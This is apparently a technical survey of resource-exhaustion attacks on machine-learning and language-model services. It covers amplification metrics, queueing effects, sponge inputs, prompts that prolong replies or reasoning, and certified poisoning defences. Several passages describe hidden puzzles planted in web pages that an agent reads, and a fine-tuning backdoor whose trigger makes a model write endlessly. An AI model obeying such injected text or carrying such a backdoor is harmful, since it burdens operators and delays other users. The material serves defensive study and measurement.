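A prompt that takes a lot of computation may delay one reply or bring down a whole service, depending largely on the system around the model. Simple formulas for pipelines and queues help explain the difference. An older theorem gives an upper limit on how accurate any learner can be when an attacker controls part of its training data.

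### Measuring amplification

The amplification factor compares an attack input with ordinary ones. For an input x and a quantity M, such as tokens, seconds or joules, Gu and colleagues define it as

AF = M(x) / (median of M over matched ordinary inputs).

Matched inputs are for the same kind of task and run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings and number of simultaneous requests. If the attacker altered an existing input, such as a photograph, the original is the natural comparison.

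The choice of comparison can greatly change the measured amplification. In *ReasoningBomb*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short prompts that make reasoning models generate very long replies. These replies were on average 286.7 times as long as the prompts, but only six to seven times as long as replies to ordinary prompts. The smaller figure is the amplification factor in the sense used here. The larger figure is less informative because a harmless request for a long story also produces a reply far longer than the request.

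*Persistent Billable State* (2026), a paper on attacks on AI agents, uses another ratio, the total input tokens that the model processes in a session divided by those in its first call. If each call resends the earlier text, an ordinary session of ten calls would have a ratio of at least ten, so readers also need the ratio for ordinary sessions.

Researchers can also spoil the comparison by choosing ordinary inputs according to the quantity under attack. If they compare an attack only with prompts that get equally long replies, they will find no amplification in length. Gu and colleagues add that timing one attack input many times measures the noise in the timing, not how well the attack works on other inputs. With language models, even a single input needs many runs because reply length varies. For the chatbot prompts described earlier, the 90th-percentile reply was on average 4.62 times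 as long as the median, so a fourfold increase based on one reply could easily be chance.

### From a slow stage to a missed deadline

Most requests pass through several stages, and an attack may slow only one of them. Let T be the normal total time, f the share of it that the attacked stage takes, and A the factor by which the attack slows that stage. The other stages still take (1 − f)T, while the attacked one now takes AfT. If the stages run one after another and nothing else changes, the total time is

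(1 − f)T + AfT = T[1 + f(A − 1)].

The request misses a deadline D only if this exceeds D. Dividing by T and solving for A gives

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f.

Suppose a reply normally takes two seconds, decoding accounts for 80% of this, and the user's software times out after ten seconds. Then f = 0.8 and D/T = 5, so the threshold is 1 + 4/0.8 = 6. At a sixfold slowdown, decoding takes 9.6 seconds and everything else takes 0.4, for a total of ten. If the attacked stage took only 10% of the normal time, the attacker would have to slow it more than 41-fold.

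This is why a large slowdown in one component can slow the whole system much less. Gu and colleagues cite SlowTrack, an attack on the software that follows objects around a self-driving car. It slowed the tracking stage by a factor of 453.8 on average, but the whole camera pipeline by a factor of 28.4. Under the formula, these averages imply that tracking normally took about 6% of the pipeline's running time.

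### Queues on a shared server

The pipeline formula covers one request, but on a shared server a slow request also delays the people behind it. Ozbas and Bastopcu (2026), in *Queueing-Aware Optimization of Reasoning Tokens for Accuracy-Latency Trade-offs in LLM Servers*, model a server that handles one request at a time, in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random at an average rate λ, and each needs a processing time S, which varies. The average amount of work arriving per unit of time is the load,

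ρ = λ · E[S],

where E means the average. The queue is stable only if ρ is below 1.

Suppose an attack makes 1% of requests need 100 times the normal work. The average work per request becomes 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.99 times normal, which pushes a server at 60% load to about 119%. The server then receives about 72 minutes of work every hour, so its backlog grows by almost 12 minutes an hour until the attack ends. The number of requests hasn't changed, so a limit on the total number would not stop the attack. Expensive requests would overload this server once they exceeded about 0.67% of the traffic.

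Delays can become serious well before that. For a stable queue, the average wait before processing starts is

E[W] = λ · E[S²] / (2(1 − ρ)),

which is known as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula. Because it contains the average of the square of S, a request that takes 100 times as long counts 10,000 times as much in the numerator. If all ordinary requests take one second and the load is 60%, the average wait is 0.75 seconds. If one request in a thousand takes 100 seconds instead, the load rises only to about 66%, but the average wait rises to 9.7 seconds, nearly 13 times as long. An operator who watched only the load might think the attack was trivial.

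Real language-model servers process many requests together, so one long request need not block everyone else. They can run out of memory instead. A request with a prompt of l tokens holds l tokens' worth of KV cache while it generates its reply, plus one more for each token it produces. Added up over a reply of o tokens, its use of memory is

l · o + (o + o²)/2,

measured in tokens of cache multiplied by steps. The square makes long replies disproportionately expensive. With a 1,000-token prompt, a reply of 5,000 tokens uses 28 times as much memory over its lifetime as a reply of 500. If 1% of requests changed in this way, the memory load would rise by 27%, even though the number of output tokens would rise by only 9%.

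In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Stability Analysis of LLM Inference with KV Cache*, Nie, Si and Zhou (2026) calculated how many requests a server can complete per second, using a version of this sum that also includes prefill. They proved that if requests arrive faster than that rate, the number in the system grows without limit under any scheduling policy. Reordering the queue can protect some users, but the server still can't finish all the work.

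They also tested the formula on real chips. For one mix of prompts and replies, it predicted a capacity of 3.26 requests a second, and the measured capacity was 3.39. When three requests arrived each second, usually no more than five were waiting, but when five arrived each second, the queue grew steadily. The error stayed below 10% in their other tests, including one with eight chips. This is good evidence for ordinary traffic, but the tests did not include attacks. Their proof that a server below capacity stays stable also assumes that each request needs only a small part of the memory, and an attacker could violate that assumption by obtaining extremely long replies. The overload result doesn't depend on that assumption.

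Operators can add chips, and Nie and colleagues suggest using the formula to decide how many. In the example with 1% expensive requests, the operator would need about twice as many chips to bring the load back to 60%.

### When a costly input becomes a system failure

Gu and colleagues identify six conditions that decide whether a costly input causes a failure. Two are already in the deadline formula: the attacked stage's share of the total time, and headroom, meaning whether the attacker can slow the stage enough to use up the spare time before the deadline. The maximum slowdown may depend more on a setting than on the attacker's skill. If an output cap stops replies at four times their usual length, an attack that works by lengthening replies is unlikely to reach a threshold of six. Many caps are looser. NMTSloth, a paper on an attack against translation models, reports that 1,370 of 1,455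 public models had limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far above the length of a typical translation. If an attack pushes replies to the limit, its amplification factor is roughly the limit divided by the usual length.

Existing limits can also replace one kind of failure with another, which Gu and colleagues call clipping. For example, a server that cuts off long replies avoids the delay but gives the user an incomplete answer. In tests of AESOP, an attack on chains of several models, operators using defences such as batching and limited buffers had to choose between a collapse in throughput and discarding 96.7% of the data.

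Accumulation matters because some systems carry the effects of one input over to the next. In the queueing example, an hour of attack leaves almost 12 minutes of unfinished work. After the attack stops, the server can spend only 40% of its time on the backlog, so clearing it takes another 29 minutes. Measuring attack requests individually would miss this recovery time.

When users share a server, overload caused by some of them can slow service for the others. *GateDrain* (2026) describes an attack that makes small devices send a shared cloud server work they would normally do themselves. Gu and colleagues report that the attack raised demand only 2.16-fold, but that when the server was near capacity, this was enough to multiply other users' 99th-percentile delay by 2.26 to 12.8, depending on how requests arrived.

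The last condition is how the system handles a late result. In simulated driving, the SlowTrack attack caused crashes in about 95% of runs, compared with about 30% for earlier attacks. A car that stopped safely whenever its perception software fell behind might avoid the crash, but its passengers would still be stranded.

### What the attacker pays

Amplification factors leave out the attacker's costs. Gu and colleagues recommend separating the one-time cost of developing an attack from the cost of each attempt, and counting failed attempts. On the victim's side, only the extra cost caused by the attack should count. If development costs F, each attempt costs a, a fraction s of attempts succeed and each success costs the victim an extra v, then after n attempts the ratio of the victim's loss to the attacker's spending is

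R = n · s · v / (F + n · a).

An attacker might spend $500 finding a suitable prompt and one cent each time they send it to a company's free chatbot. Suppose half of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the company $2.56, roughly the difference in cost between a short reply and the longest possible one at the Claude Opus 5.5 prices given earlier. After 100 attempts, the company has lost $128 and the attacker has spent $501. After 10,000 attempts, the company has lost $12,800, about 21 times the $600 the attacker has spent. Attacks that are expensive to develop therefore pay off only if the attacker can repeat them many times before the company reacts.

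The ratio also depends on who pays for the tokens. Liu and colleagues point out that under a flat-fee subscription, the provider pays nearly all the cost of each additional token, even if the attackers use their own accounts. *Persistent Billable State* covers attacks in which the attacker controls only the text that an outside tool returns to someone else's agent, and the agent's owner pays to process it.

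Developing an attack need not be expensive either. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) counts only the cost of electricity for attackers who develop prompts on their own copy of a model, and only the cost of a single query and response for those who use plain instructions that lead to long outputs. Trial and error on a commercial endpoint costs more because the attacker has to pay for every test. The attacker also has to wait for the long replies.

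An attack with a low ratio can still be a threat. Gu and colleagues note that someone who wants to cause an accident may be willing to spend a lot to delay just one of a vehicle's actions.

### How much corrupted data a learner can tolerate

The basic theoretical question about loss of model integrity is how accurate a model can be if part of its training data is malicious. Kearns and Li answered it for a simple but very general setting. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) gives a short version of their proof.

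The learner receives labelled examples and has to find a rule for classifying new ones. It succeeds if, with high probability, its rule has an error rate below ε on clean data. Each training example has an independent probability η of falling into the attacker's hands, and the attacker can then replace both the input and the label with anything. Kearns and Li proved that no learning algorithm can guarantee success in the worst case unless

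η < ε / (1 + ε).

For a target error of 5%, the limit is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%.

The proof uses two possible rules that look identical to the learner. Suppose both rules classify 95% of an office's mail the same way. The other 5% is invoices from one supplier, which one rule accepts and the other marks as spam. Choosing the wrong rule therefore gives an error rate of exactly 5%, which is barely too high.

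Whenever the attacker gets the chance, he inserts one of these invoices with the wrong label. Out of 10,000 training messages, he controls about 476 on average. Of the remaining 9,524, 5% are invoices with the correct label, which is also about 476. The training data therefore contains equal numbers of invoices labelled "spam" and "not spam", as it would if the other rule were true. Collecting more data doesn't help, because the two labels stay equally common. An attacker who controls more than 4.8% of the messages can leave the excess unaltered.

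The same formula gives about η/(1 − η) as the lowest error a learner can guarantee at corruption level η, or about 1.01% when 1% of the data is corrupted. According to *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026), learners that choose the rule with the fewest mistakes on the training data can roughly achieve this error, and learners that make random predictions can halve it. The invoice example suggests why, because a learner that tosses a coin for each invoice gets half of them right whichever rule is true.

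These results assume the worst possible distribution of data, and a real dataset may be easier to defend. They also assume an attacker who can change the inputs. Suppose instead that labels flip at random with probability η. A rule whose true error rate is R will then disagree with the training labels at a rate of

η + (1 − 2η)R.

If 20% of labels are flipped at random, a rule with 5% true error disagrees with 23% of the labels, and a rule with 10% true error disagrees with 26%. The more accurate rule still disagrees with fewer labels, so a learner with enough data can tolerate any rate of flipping below 50%. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to 1/(1 − 2η)², where η is the fraction of labels flipped, so 40% flipping requires 25 times as much data as no flipping. A spammer who can write new messages is therefore much more dangerous than an employee who carelessly mislabels old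 ones.

The positive results also require a rule that fits the clean data perfectly, and real models rarely have one. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) found that adding 3% poisoned data could raise a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 23%, even with a simple defence in place. This rise is much larger than the three percentage points or so that the formula might suggest, but the formula's guarantee did not apply because the classifier already misclassified 12% of clean reviews.

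Diochnos also distinguishes malicious noise from poisoning. In the noise model, the attacker can change only examples that are selected at random. In a poisoning attack, the attacker chooses which examples to change, within a fixed budget, and so could concentrate on the few that cover a rare case.

### What certified defences guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of harm. Most of these proofs cover individual predictions. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) proves, for each test input, that the model's answer would stay the same if an attacker inserted or removed up to a certain number of training examples.

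The method divides the training data into separate parts, trains a classifier on each part and takes a vote among the classifiers. The division must ensure that inserting or removing one example affects only one part, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 620 of 1,000 classifiers label a message as spam. An attacker has to change 120 votes to produce a tie, so 119 insertions or removals can't alter the result. Replacing an example counts as one removal and one insertion, so the guarantee covers only 59 replacements.

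A certified answer is guaranteed to be stable but may still be wrong, so *Run-Off Election* (2023) measures defences by their certified fraction, the share of test inputs for which the answer is both correct and certified. This share falls as the attacker's budget, the number of training examples they can poison, rises. In a training set of a million examples, a budget of 119 is about 0.01% of the data.

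The main disadvantage of voting methods is the amount of computation and data they require. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024) notes that they may require thousands of models, all of which have to run for every prediction, and potentially thousands of times as much data as a single classifier needs. Splitting a fixed dataset into more parts limits the influence of each poisoned example but leaves each classifier with less data to learn from.

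*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that poisoning becomes too strong for any defence when the poisoned fraction of the training data reaches roughly 1/n, where n is the number of clean examples that the most efficient learner needs for accurate predictions. A defence can split a dataset of N examples into about N/n parts, train a good classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. An attacker then has to corrupt a sizeable share of them to win the vote, which helps to explain the threshold. If a task needs 1,000 clean examples, the danger would begin at around one poisoned example in a thousand. Tasks that take a lot of data to learn would be easier to poison.

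Other guarantees concern average performance. Steinhardt and colleagues calculated approximate upper limits on the loss that an attacker could cause when the developer removes outliers and then trains as usual. They assumed that the dataset is large enough for training and test errors to be similar, and that unusual but genuine examples have little effect on the model. Such a limit could reassure a developer about overall accuracy, but it wouldn't show that any particular prediction is safe.

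Most of these methods require developers to change how they train. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) instead certifies standard training by treating the search for a successful attack as an optimisation problem. Its certification is exact, so it doesn't reject models that are safe. But such problems can take exponential time to solve in the worst case, so the approach seems impractical for large language models.

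### What the models leave out

The queueing formulas assume a constant average load, but real traffic varies during the day. If a server is at 90% load at its busiest hour, it becomes overloaded when about one request in 900 takes 100 times as much computation as usual, compared with one in 150 at 60% load. An attacker can choose the busiest hour. When responses are delayed, some users give up, which reduces the load, while others send the same request again, which increases it.

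Servers can adapt too. *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees* describes a scheduler that limits how quickly requests start and, if memory runs out, sends the newest ones back to the queue. This reduces sudden peaks in memory use, but it can't help if average demand for memory exceeds capacity, because the server still has to complete every request eventually.

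A server can escape that limit by refusing requests, shortening replies or passing work to a smaller model. Formulas that assume a fixed workload then no longer apply to it, and the operator has to measure how many useful answers people still get. Attackers may adapt, for example by keeping each request just below the thresholds that trigger these measures.

The theorem on malicious noise has a different gap. It concerns the average error, which weights each kind of input by how common it is. A backdoor that affects one input in 100,000 raises the average error by at most 0.001 percentage points, even if those inputs are very important to someone. Such an attack may need very little data, since about 250 poisoned documents were enough for one backdoor in a language model. A certificate for an individual prediction can cover a rare input, but only the exact input that the developer checked.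 For example, a certificate for a picture of a stop sign does not cover the same picture with a small sticker on the sign.

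## Experiments that make a single model compute too much

The formulas for pipelines and queues take the extra work caused by an attack as given. Since 2020 researchers have measured this extra work, mostly by sending attack inputs to one model and comparing the time, energy or output length with those of ordinary inputs. Reported increases range from 9% to 6,000-fold. Much of this range comes from differences in output caps and in what counts as an ordinary input.

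### Sponge examples

*Sponge Examples* (Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) introduced inputs that make a neural network use as much time or energy as possible. A sponge example has the same number of characters or pixels as an ordinary input, so limiting input size doesn't stop it.

An attacker can make a text model do more work by increasing the number of tokens it has to process. The tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens, has single tokens for common words but breaks unfamiliar words into pieces. One rare 16-letter word takes four tokens, the same word with a typo takes seven, and an unusual string of 16 characters can take 16. A translation model given more input tokens may also write a much longer output.

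With images, the attacker reduces the number of zeros inside the network, so chips designed to skip zeros save less energy. Most of the zeros come from ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero.

Shumailov and colleagues searched for such inputs with a genetic algorithm. The algorithm runs a pool of random sentences or images through the model, keeps the tenth with the highest energy use or response time, and combines and alters those at random to make a new pool. It then repeats the process. An attacker with white-box access can estimate energy use from the model's internal values, while one with black-box access measures response time or energy use.

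The table shows the results of the white-box search on six language tasks. Each figure is the energy a GPU used on the largest inputs tested for that task, relative to ordinary text of the same length.

| Task | Random text | Sponge examples |
|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 13.5 | 26.6 |
| English to French | 2.7 | 4.3 |
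| English to German, 2016 test | 1.6 | 27.8 |
| English to German, 2018 test | 1.4 | 30.8 |
| English to Russian | 2.8 | 26.4 |

The increase was close to 30-fold for three of the four translators, but the grammar model used only about twice as much energy, and almost all of that increase came from random text. On the pronoun task, random text had half the effect of the sponge examples. An attacker could therefore do a lot of damage on that task without any search, whereas the search produced nearly all of the increase for English to German. In the abstract of the paper's first version, Shumailov and colleagues made a bolder claim, that energy use increased by a factor of 10 to 200.

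They also attacked Microsoft's Azure translation service without knowing anything about its model. They used 50-character inputs, guided only by the response time, and raised the delay from about one millisecond to as much as six seconds. They repeated the attack four times with similar results, which is good evidence that an outsider can find slow inputs through an ordinary account.

The resulting factor of 6,000 is much harder to interpret, because it divides the longest delay under attack by the average delay for ordinary text. That average, one millisecond, is also very short for a neural translation. The service may have stored its answers to common sentences, but Shumailov and colleagues did not know whether it did. If it did, part of the increase came from comparing a new translation with a stored one. On the translators they ran themselves, the largest increase in time was about 43-fold.

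### Why images are harder to make expensive

The effect on image classifiers was much smaller. *The Impact of Uniform Inputs on Activation Sparsity and Energy-Latency Attacks* (Müller and Quiring, 2024) repeated the attack on seven of them. In ResNet-18, a small classifier, ordinary photographs left 59.2% of the values non-zero after ReLU, and sponge examples raised this to about 67%. If energy use rose in proportion, sponge examples would increase it by about 14%, and even an image that left no zeros would increase it by only 69%.

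Müller and Quiring noticed that the most effective images had large areas of flat colour. The early layers of these networks look for small patterns such as edges. They find none in a flat area, so their outputs cluster around zero. The next step, batch normalisation, rescales each output x to

γ(x − μ)/s + β,

where the four constants are fixed after training. If γ is positive, the result is above zero whenever

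x > μ − βs/γ.

In common networks such as ResNet, this threshold is more often negative than positive, so values clustered tightly around zero tend to fall above it, and ReLU leaves them unchanged. A detailed picture produces a wider spread of values, many of which fall below the threshold and become zero.

This explanation led to an attack that uses nearly uniform images, which take almost no computation to make. They left 71.0% of the values in ResNet-18 non-zero. The 100 most effective photographs from a standard collection reached 68.0%, slightly more than the images from the earlier methods, which took far longer to produce. The earlier methods did slightly better on other networks.

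Some unusual networks are more exposed, such as spiking neural networks, whose neurons send occasional pulses. On specialised chips, the energy these networks use is roughly proportional to the number of pulses. In *Driving up Inference Energy on SNNs*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos (2026) altered each input to increase the network's work by a factor of 1.5 to 2.6, while the network gave the same answer in at least 98% of cases. The owner of a battery-powered sensor would see correct results, but the battery would run down too fast. However, the researchers had to compute a separate alteration for each input, which may take too long on a live sensor. Adding a single fixed pattern to every input increased the work by only 9% to 24%.

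They argue that a fixed pattern would achieve even less against an ordinary network, because the number of multiplications hardly depends on the input. Attackers have therefore looked for other steps to slow down. One attack stops inputs from leaving an early-exit network early. Another, Phantom Sponges, makes an object detector propose huge numbers of boxes, which the software then has to compare. Phantom Sponges also reports an earlier, unsuccessful attempt to make the detector's own layers do more computation.

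### Postponing the end of a reply

Language models are more vulnerable because they run again for every token they write. An attacker can lengthen a reply by making the end-of-sequence token less likely. In the simplest case, where the chance of stopping is p at every step and the output cap is B tokens, the average length of a reply is

(1 − (1 − p)^B) / p.

If the probability p of stopping at each token is 1/400 and replies are capped at 2,000 tokens, the average reply is about 397 tokens long. If an attacker makes stopping ten times less likely, the average rises to 1,574 tokens, which is only about four times as long because many replies now reach the cap. Even if the model never stopped by itself, replies would be only about five times as long as the original average.

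In *NMTSloth*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2022) attacked translation models in this way. They used white-box access to calculate which part of a sentence most influenced when the translation ended, then made a small change there. In one example, a single extra letter in a German sentence increased the translation time from 0.9 to 20.4 seconds. Across three widely used translators, changing one character or token increased the delay by between 85% and 3,153%.

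Such increases are possible because most public translation models have output limits of 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a sentence normally needs. Developers choose these high limits mainly to stop endless loops. The software also lets them limit the running time, but none of the 1,438 models whose settings Chen and colleagues could read had such a limit. Chen and colleagues reject a low fixed output limit because it would cut off legitimate long translations. A limit proportional to the length of the source text might avoid this, but it would suit a chatbot less well, because a short question can need a long answer.

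*LLMEffiChecker*, by Feng, Han and colleagues, later extended the method to nine models, including one that writes code, and added a black-box version. Average increases in delay ranged from 325% to 3,244%. Most of the 20,543 public models they examined had limits above 300 tokens, but only two of the ten most downloaded did. The other eight had limits between 50 and 300, so the potential for amplification was much smaller for many of the models people actually used.

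Attacks on general-purpose language models usually add text to the prompt rather than change a word in it. *Engorgio* (Dong et al., 2024) searches for prompts that lower the end-of-sequence token's score relative to the other tokens throughout the reply. The search requires access to those scores, which commercial services generally don't provide.

Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chatter Attack* that a long reply is also hard for an attacker to control, because the model chooses its tokens at random. The text is different every time, and one unexpected token can lead it away from what the attacker intended. They instead try to control only a short opening phrase that expresses doubt. A model that begins by doubting itself tends to keep checking and reconsidering.

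Their search also aims to make the model give more weight to the opening phrase later on, particularly after words it uses to reconsider its reasoning. The search also aims to make each next token less predictable, because models normally become more certain as they approach an answer.

Miao and colleagues support this design with a theorem. In simplified form, suppose that the opening phrase appears with probability π and that the chance of stopping at any later step is at most q. If the output cap is high enough, the average length of the reply is at least

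π / (2q).

For example, if the phrase appears in 80% of replies and the chance of stopping never exceeds one in 10,000, the average reply has at least 4,000 tokens. The theorem is less informative about whether the attack can make q that small, because the link between the two further goals and the chance of stopping is an assumption.

Miao and colleagues tested the attack on several models with mathematics, coding and general questions, and it produced longer replies than more than ten earlier methods. Its largest effect was on a collection of school mathematics problems, where it made the reply 31.5 times as long. A black-box version, which uses the results of earlier attempts to choose the next prompt, reached 18.5 times. Both figures are maximums, so a typical attempt would lengthen the reply by less.

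In *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service*, Manu, Guo and colleagues (2025) compared two black-box methods under the same conditions. One evolves prompts of a few English words, much as the search for sponge examples does. The other trains a small model to write prompts that lead to replies of a chosen length. They measured reply length as a multiple of the victim model's context window, the amount of text it is designed to handle at once.

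On Phi-3, a small model from Microsoft, replies to the evolved prompts averaged 1.39 context windows, and replies to the trained model's prompts averaged 2.70. The lengths varied a lot, with standard deviations of 1.14 and 1.43. About 25% of the evolved prompts led to replies of at least two windows, compared with 64% of the trained model's prompts. In 46% of the trials with the trained model's prompts, Phi-3 was still writing when it reached the experiment's length limit.

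The experiment is good evidence that an attacker can delay the end of a reply without seeing inside the model. It is harder to say how much extra computation the attack caused, because Phi-3 was given a few disconnected words to continue, and a model may ramble after such a prompt even if nobody has optimised it. The natural comparison would be with other random words.

### Making a reasoning model think for longer

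Reasoning models give attackers another target because they can generate a lot of text before they begin to answer. Gu and colleagues mention a report of a single harmless-looking prompt that triggered tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Some ordinary questions need that many, so a count that high is a sign of an attack only if the question was easy.

*OverThink* (Kumar et al., 2025) describes an attack on people who use a reasoning model to read other people's text. The attacker hides an unrelated puzzle in that text, such as on a web page. When the model reads the page to answer a user's question, it also works on the puzzle. The user may still get a correct answer, so they may notice only the delay or the bill. The attacker doesn't need an account with the service, and whoever runs the model pays for the extra reasoning.

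To use ReasoningBomb, described earlier, an attacker must first train a model to write prompts. The model can then produce many different prompts, so blocking individual ones is less useful to a provider.

*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on commercial services that show only the finished text. The attacker can measure the length of a reply but cannot calculate how a change to the prompt would affect it. Trying changes at random would be slow because a large model represents a 100-token prompt as about 400,000 numbers (4,096 per token). Every attempt also costs money.

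To reduce the number of attempts, Li and colleagues search over a much shorter list of numbers, z. They multiply it by a fixed random matrix A to get a full-sized list,

E = Az,

and replace each part of E with the nearest real token. They send the resulting prompt to the service, measure the reply and adjust z. This works if a few directions of change account for most of the effect on length, which they believe is true of large language models.

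Researchers found prompts that produced excessively long replies from services based on the GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini models. They then used a private server with 16 accelerators to test the effect on other users. Five attack requests a minute made replies take up to 100 times as long and reduced throughput to as little as 1% of normal. In extreme cases the server failed completely.

Such a low rate can have this effect because long requests pile up. The average number of requests in progress is the arrival rate multiplied by the time each one takes, so five requests a minute that take 20 minutes each would keep an average of 100 in progress, all holding cache memory. Li and colleagues note that commercial services often allow ten requests a minute. But a large provider has far more than 16 accelerators, and Li and colleagues did not measure a loss of throughput on a commercial service. They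 showed that the prompts work on commercial models and that similar prompts can overload a small server, which is less than the abstract might suggest.

### Training a model to be expensive

An attacker who can interfere with training doesn't have to find expensive inputs, because the model itself can be made wasteful. Cinà, Demontis and colleagues (2022), in *Energy-Latency Attacks via Sponge Poisoning*, consider a company that pays someone else to train an image classifier. A dishonest trainer adjusts the parameters to minimise

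(total prediction error) − λ · (energy use on a chosen part of the training data).

The first term keeps the classifier accurate, and the second, weighted by the constant λ, rewards higher energy use. The company can test the finished model's accuracy and find nothing wrong, although every ordinary input now takes more energy than it should.

Energy use is hard to optimise directly, so Cinà and colleagues approximate it by the number of non-zero values in the network. Each value φ adds

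φ² / (φ² + σ)

to the total, where σ is a small positive constant. This is zero if φ is zero and close to one if φ is much larger than √σ in size. The measure used for sponge examples rewarded large values rather than many non-zero ones. That works less well in training, where developers commonly use a technique called weight decay to keep a model's parameters small.

Cinà and colleagues report that the attack can remove almost all the benefit of chips that skip zeros, but can do no damage beyond that. They describe an early chip of this kind that halved energy use and raised throughput by 37%. If a poisoned model gave it no zeros to skip, energy use would double and each input would take about 37% longer. This would matter for a battery-powered device, but it is far smaller than the 30-fold increases that attackers have achieved with text.

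A company could detect the attack by measuring energy use as well as accuracy, but if it announces an energy limit in advance, the trainer can choose λ to keep the model just below it. Further training with the sign of the energy term reversed reduces the waste, but Cinà and colleagues warn that such repairs may be too expensive for most users.

Language models can be trained to write too much. In *Denial-of-Service Poisoning Attacks on Large Language Models*, Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024) first simply asked seven models for very long outputs, such as thousands of repetitions of a word. The models often refused or stopped early, and the average reply stayed below 2,000 tokens. Gao and colleagues suspected that models rarely write more than the longest examples they saw in fine-tuning, the additional training that adapts a model to a task. Current reasoning models often write much more than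 2,000 tokens, so simply asking may now be more effective.

They then fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's commercial service, for less than a dollar, on nine ordinary examples and one very long repetitive reply. They compared the result with a version trained on ten ordinary examples, using 100 requests to repeat something. The average reply rose from 489 tokens to 16,384, the most the model could produce, so every reply must have reached the cap. Replies to ordinary questions kept the same length and quality.

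The attack depended on the type of bad example. When the single bad example was a long article, a piece of code or a recursive pattern, replies averaged fewer than 1,500 tokens, even for the request used in training. That one example also made up a tenth of the training data, because OpenAI required at least ten examples. It may have much less influence among thousands of others.

Gao and colleagues also studied attackers who publish a model for others to download. These attackers can create a denial-of-service backdoor by adding a trigger to some training examples and removing the end-of-sequence token from them. The model then behaves normally until a prompt includes the trigger, which makes it keep writing. In AI agents, a similar backdoor can cause an endless loop of repeated actions.

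### What the headline factors measure

The experiments are hard to compare because researchers calculate ratios from different quantities. Gu and colleagues found the same problem in their survey, where some papers report delays, others energy or output length, and others the number of crashes. The table shows how the best-known figures for attacks on text were calculated.

| Experiment | Headline figure | What it compares |
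|---|---|---|
| Shumailov and colleagues, Azure | 6,000 times | Longest delay under attack with average ordinary delay |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 3,153% more | Delay for an altered sentence with delay for the original |
| Miao and colleagues | 31.5 times | Largest increase in the length of a reply |
| Manu and colleagues | 2.70 | Length of the reply with the context window |
| Li and colleagues | Up to 100 times | Delay on a shared server during the attack with normal delay |
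| Gao and colleagues | 16,384 tokens, up from 489 | Maximum length with normal length for the same requests |
| Liu and colleagues (ReasoningBomb) | 286.7 times | Length of the reply with length of the prompt |

The GPT-4o result is the easiest to check because every reply reached the cap. The amplification factor is therefore the cap divided by the normal length, or 16,384/489 ≈ 33.5. A cap of 4,096 would have reduced it to 8.4. The researchers' choice of task matters just as much because it affects the normal length. With a cap of 16,384, an attack that always reaches it has a factor of 164 if the normal reply is 100 tokens, but only about four if it is 4,000.

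The same calculation probably explains much of the result for translators. If a model has a limit of 512 tokens and normally translates a sentence into 16, an attack can make the translation at most 32 times as long. Chen and colleagues report increases of up to 3,153%, which means that the translation took about 32.5 times as long. They designed the attack to reach the limit, so it is reasonable to read this figure as a measure of how loose the limits were.

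Dividing by the length of the prompt, as in the ReasoningBomb figure discussed earlier, is more misleading. An attacker could raise the ratio by writing shorter prompts, without causing the provider any extra work. The ratio is useful for judging how much text an attacker has to send, but the price of the tokens is usually more relevant for that purpose.

Manu and colleagues' measure has a similar weakness. A model with a small context window can score highly after writing relatively little, while one with a million-token window would score almost zero even if it wrote 100,000 tokens in response to a greeting. The measure works for comparing two attacks on the same model, which is how they used it.

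The attacks can still do harm. A reply of 16,384 tokens takes the same computing time whether researchers compare it with a reply of 100 tokens or one of 4,000. To estimate the damage, an operator needs the number of extra tokens per request and the share of attempts that succeed, and a maximum factor provides neither.

### Whether attacks work on other models

A factor measured on one model may also differ greatly on another. Shumailov and colleagues took sponge examples designed for one English-to-German translator and sent them to three others. GPU energy use rose by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8, compared with 41 on the original model. An attacker who can't query the target in advance would therefore lose most of the effect.

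Attacks can also become outdated. Li and colleagues argue that small spelling changes, which were very effective against translation models, now work much less well because modern language models cope better with typing errors. Their own attack avoids this problem by searching on the target model itself, but the attacker then needs resources to run the search.

The results for object detectors are similar. In *EVADE*, Monteuuis and co-authors tested four attacks meant to slow detectors down, and found that the attacks were hard to transfer between models and easy to weaken. This is plausible because, as Gu and colleagues note, the time needed to remove duplicate boxes depends on how confident the detector must be to keep a box, how many boxes the software retains, and whether it compares boxes only within the same class. An attack that produces thousands of extra boxes on one detector may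 fail on another that discards them before the slow comparison begins.

But four attacks are a small sample, and future ones may transfer better. An attacker could search for images that slow several detectors at once. An attacker who knows which detector a product uses, because it is openly available, may not need the attack to transfer at all.

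## Experiments on shared servers and agents, and the limits that protect them

An attacker who makes a model write for ten minutes wastes some of the operator's computing time, but denies service only if other users' replies are delayed or blocked. Most experiments on single models measured only the attack request, so they don't show whether other users would be affected. Other researchers have attacked shared servers and AI agents, where they could measure the effect on other users.

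### Measuring the harm to other users

The basic experiment compares legitimate requests during an attack with similar requests without one. Extra ordinary traffic would also slow a server, so a careful test keeps the total number of requests the same in both conditions.

Averages and percentiles can give very different impressions of the same attack. Suppose 985 of 1,000 legitimate requests take one second and the other 15 take a minute. The median and the 95th percentile are both one second, the average is 1.9 seconds and the 99th percentile is 60. An operator who watched only the median would see nothing wrong. The 99th percentile can miss harm too. If five requests take ten minutes each and the rest take one second, the 99th percentile is still one second, but the average is four. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* reports a similar result from one test, in which the average time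 to first token was 1.07 seconds and the 99th percentile was only 0.56.

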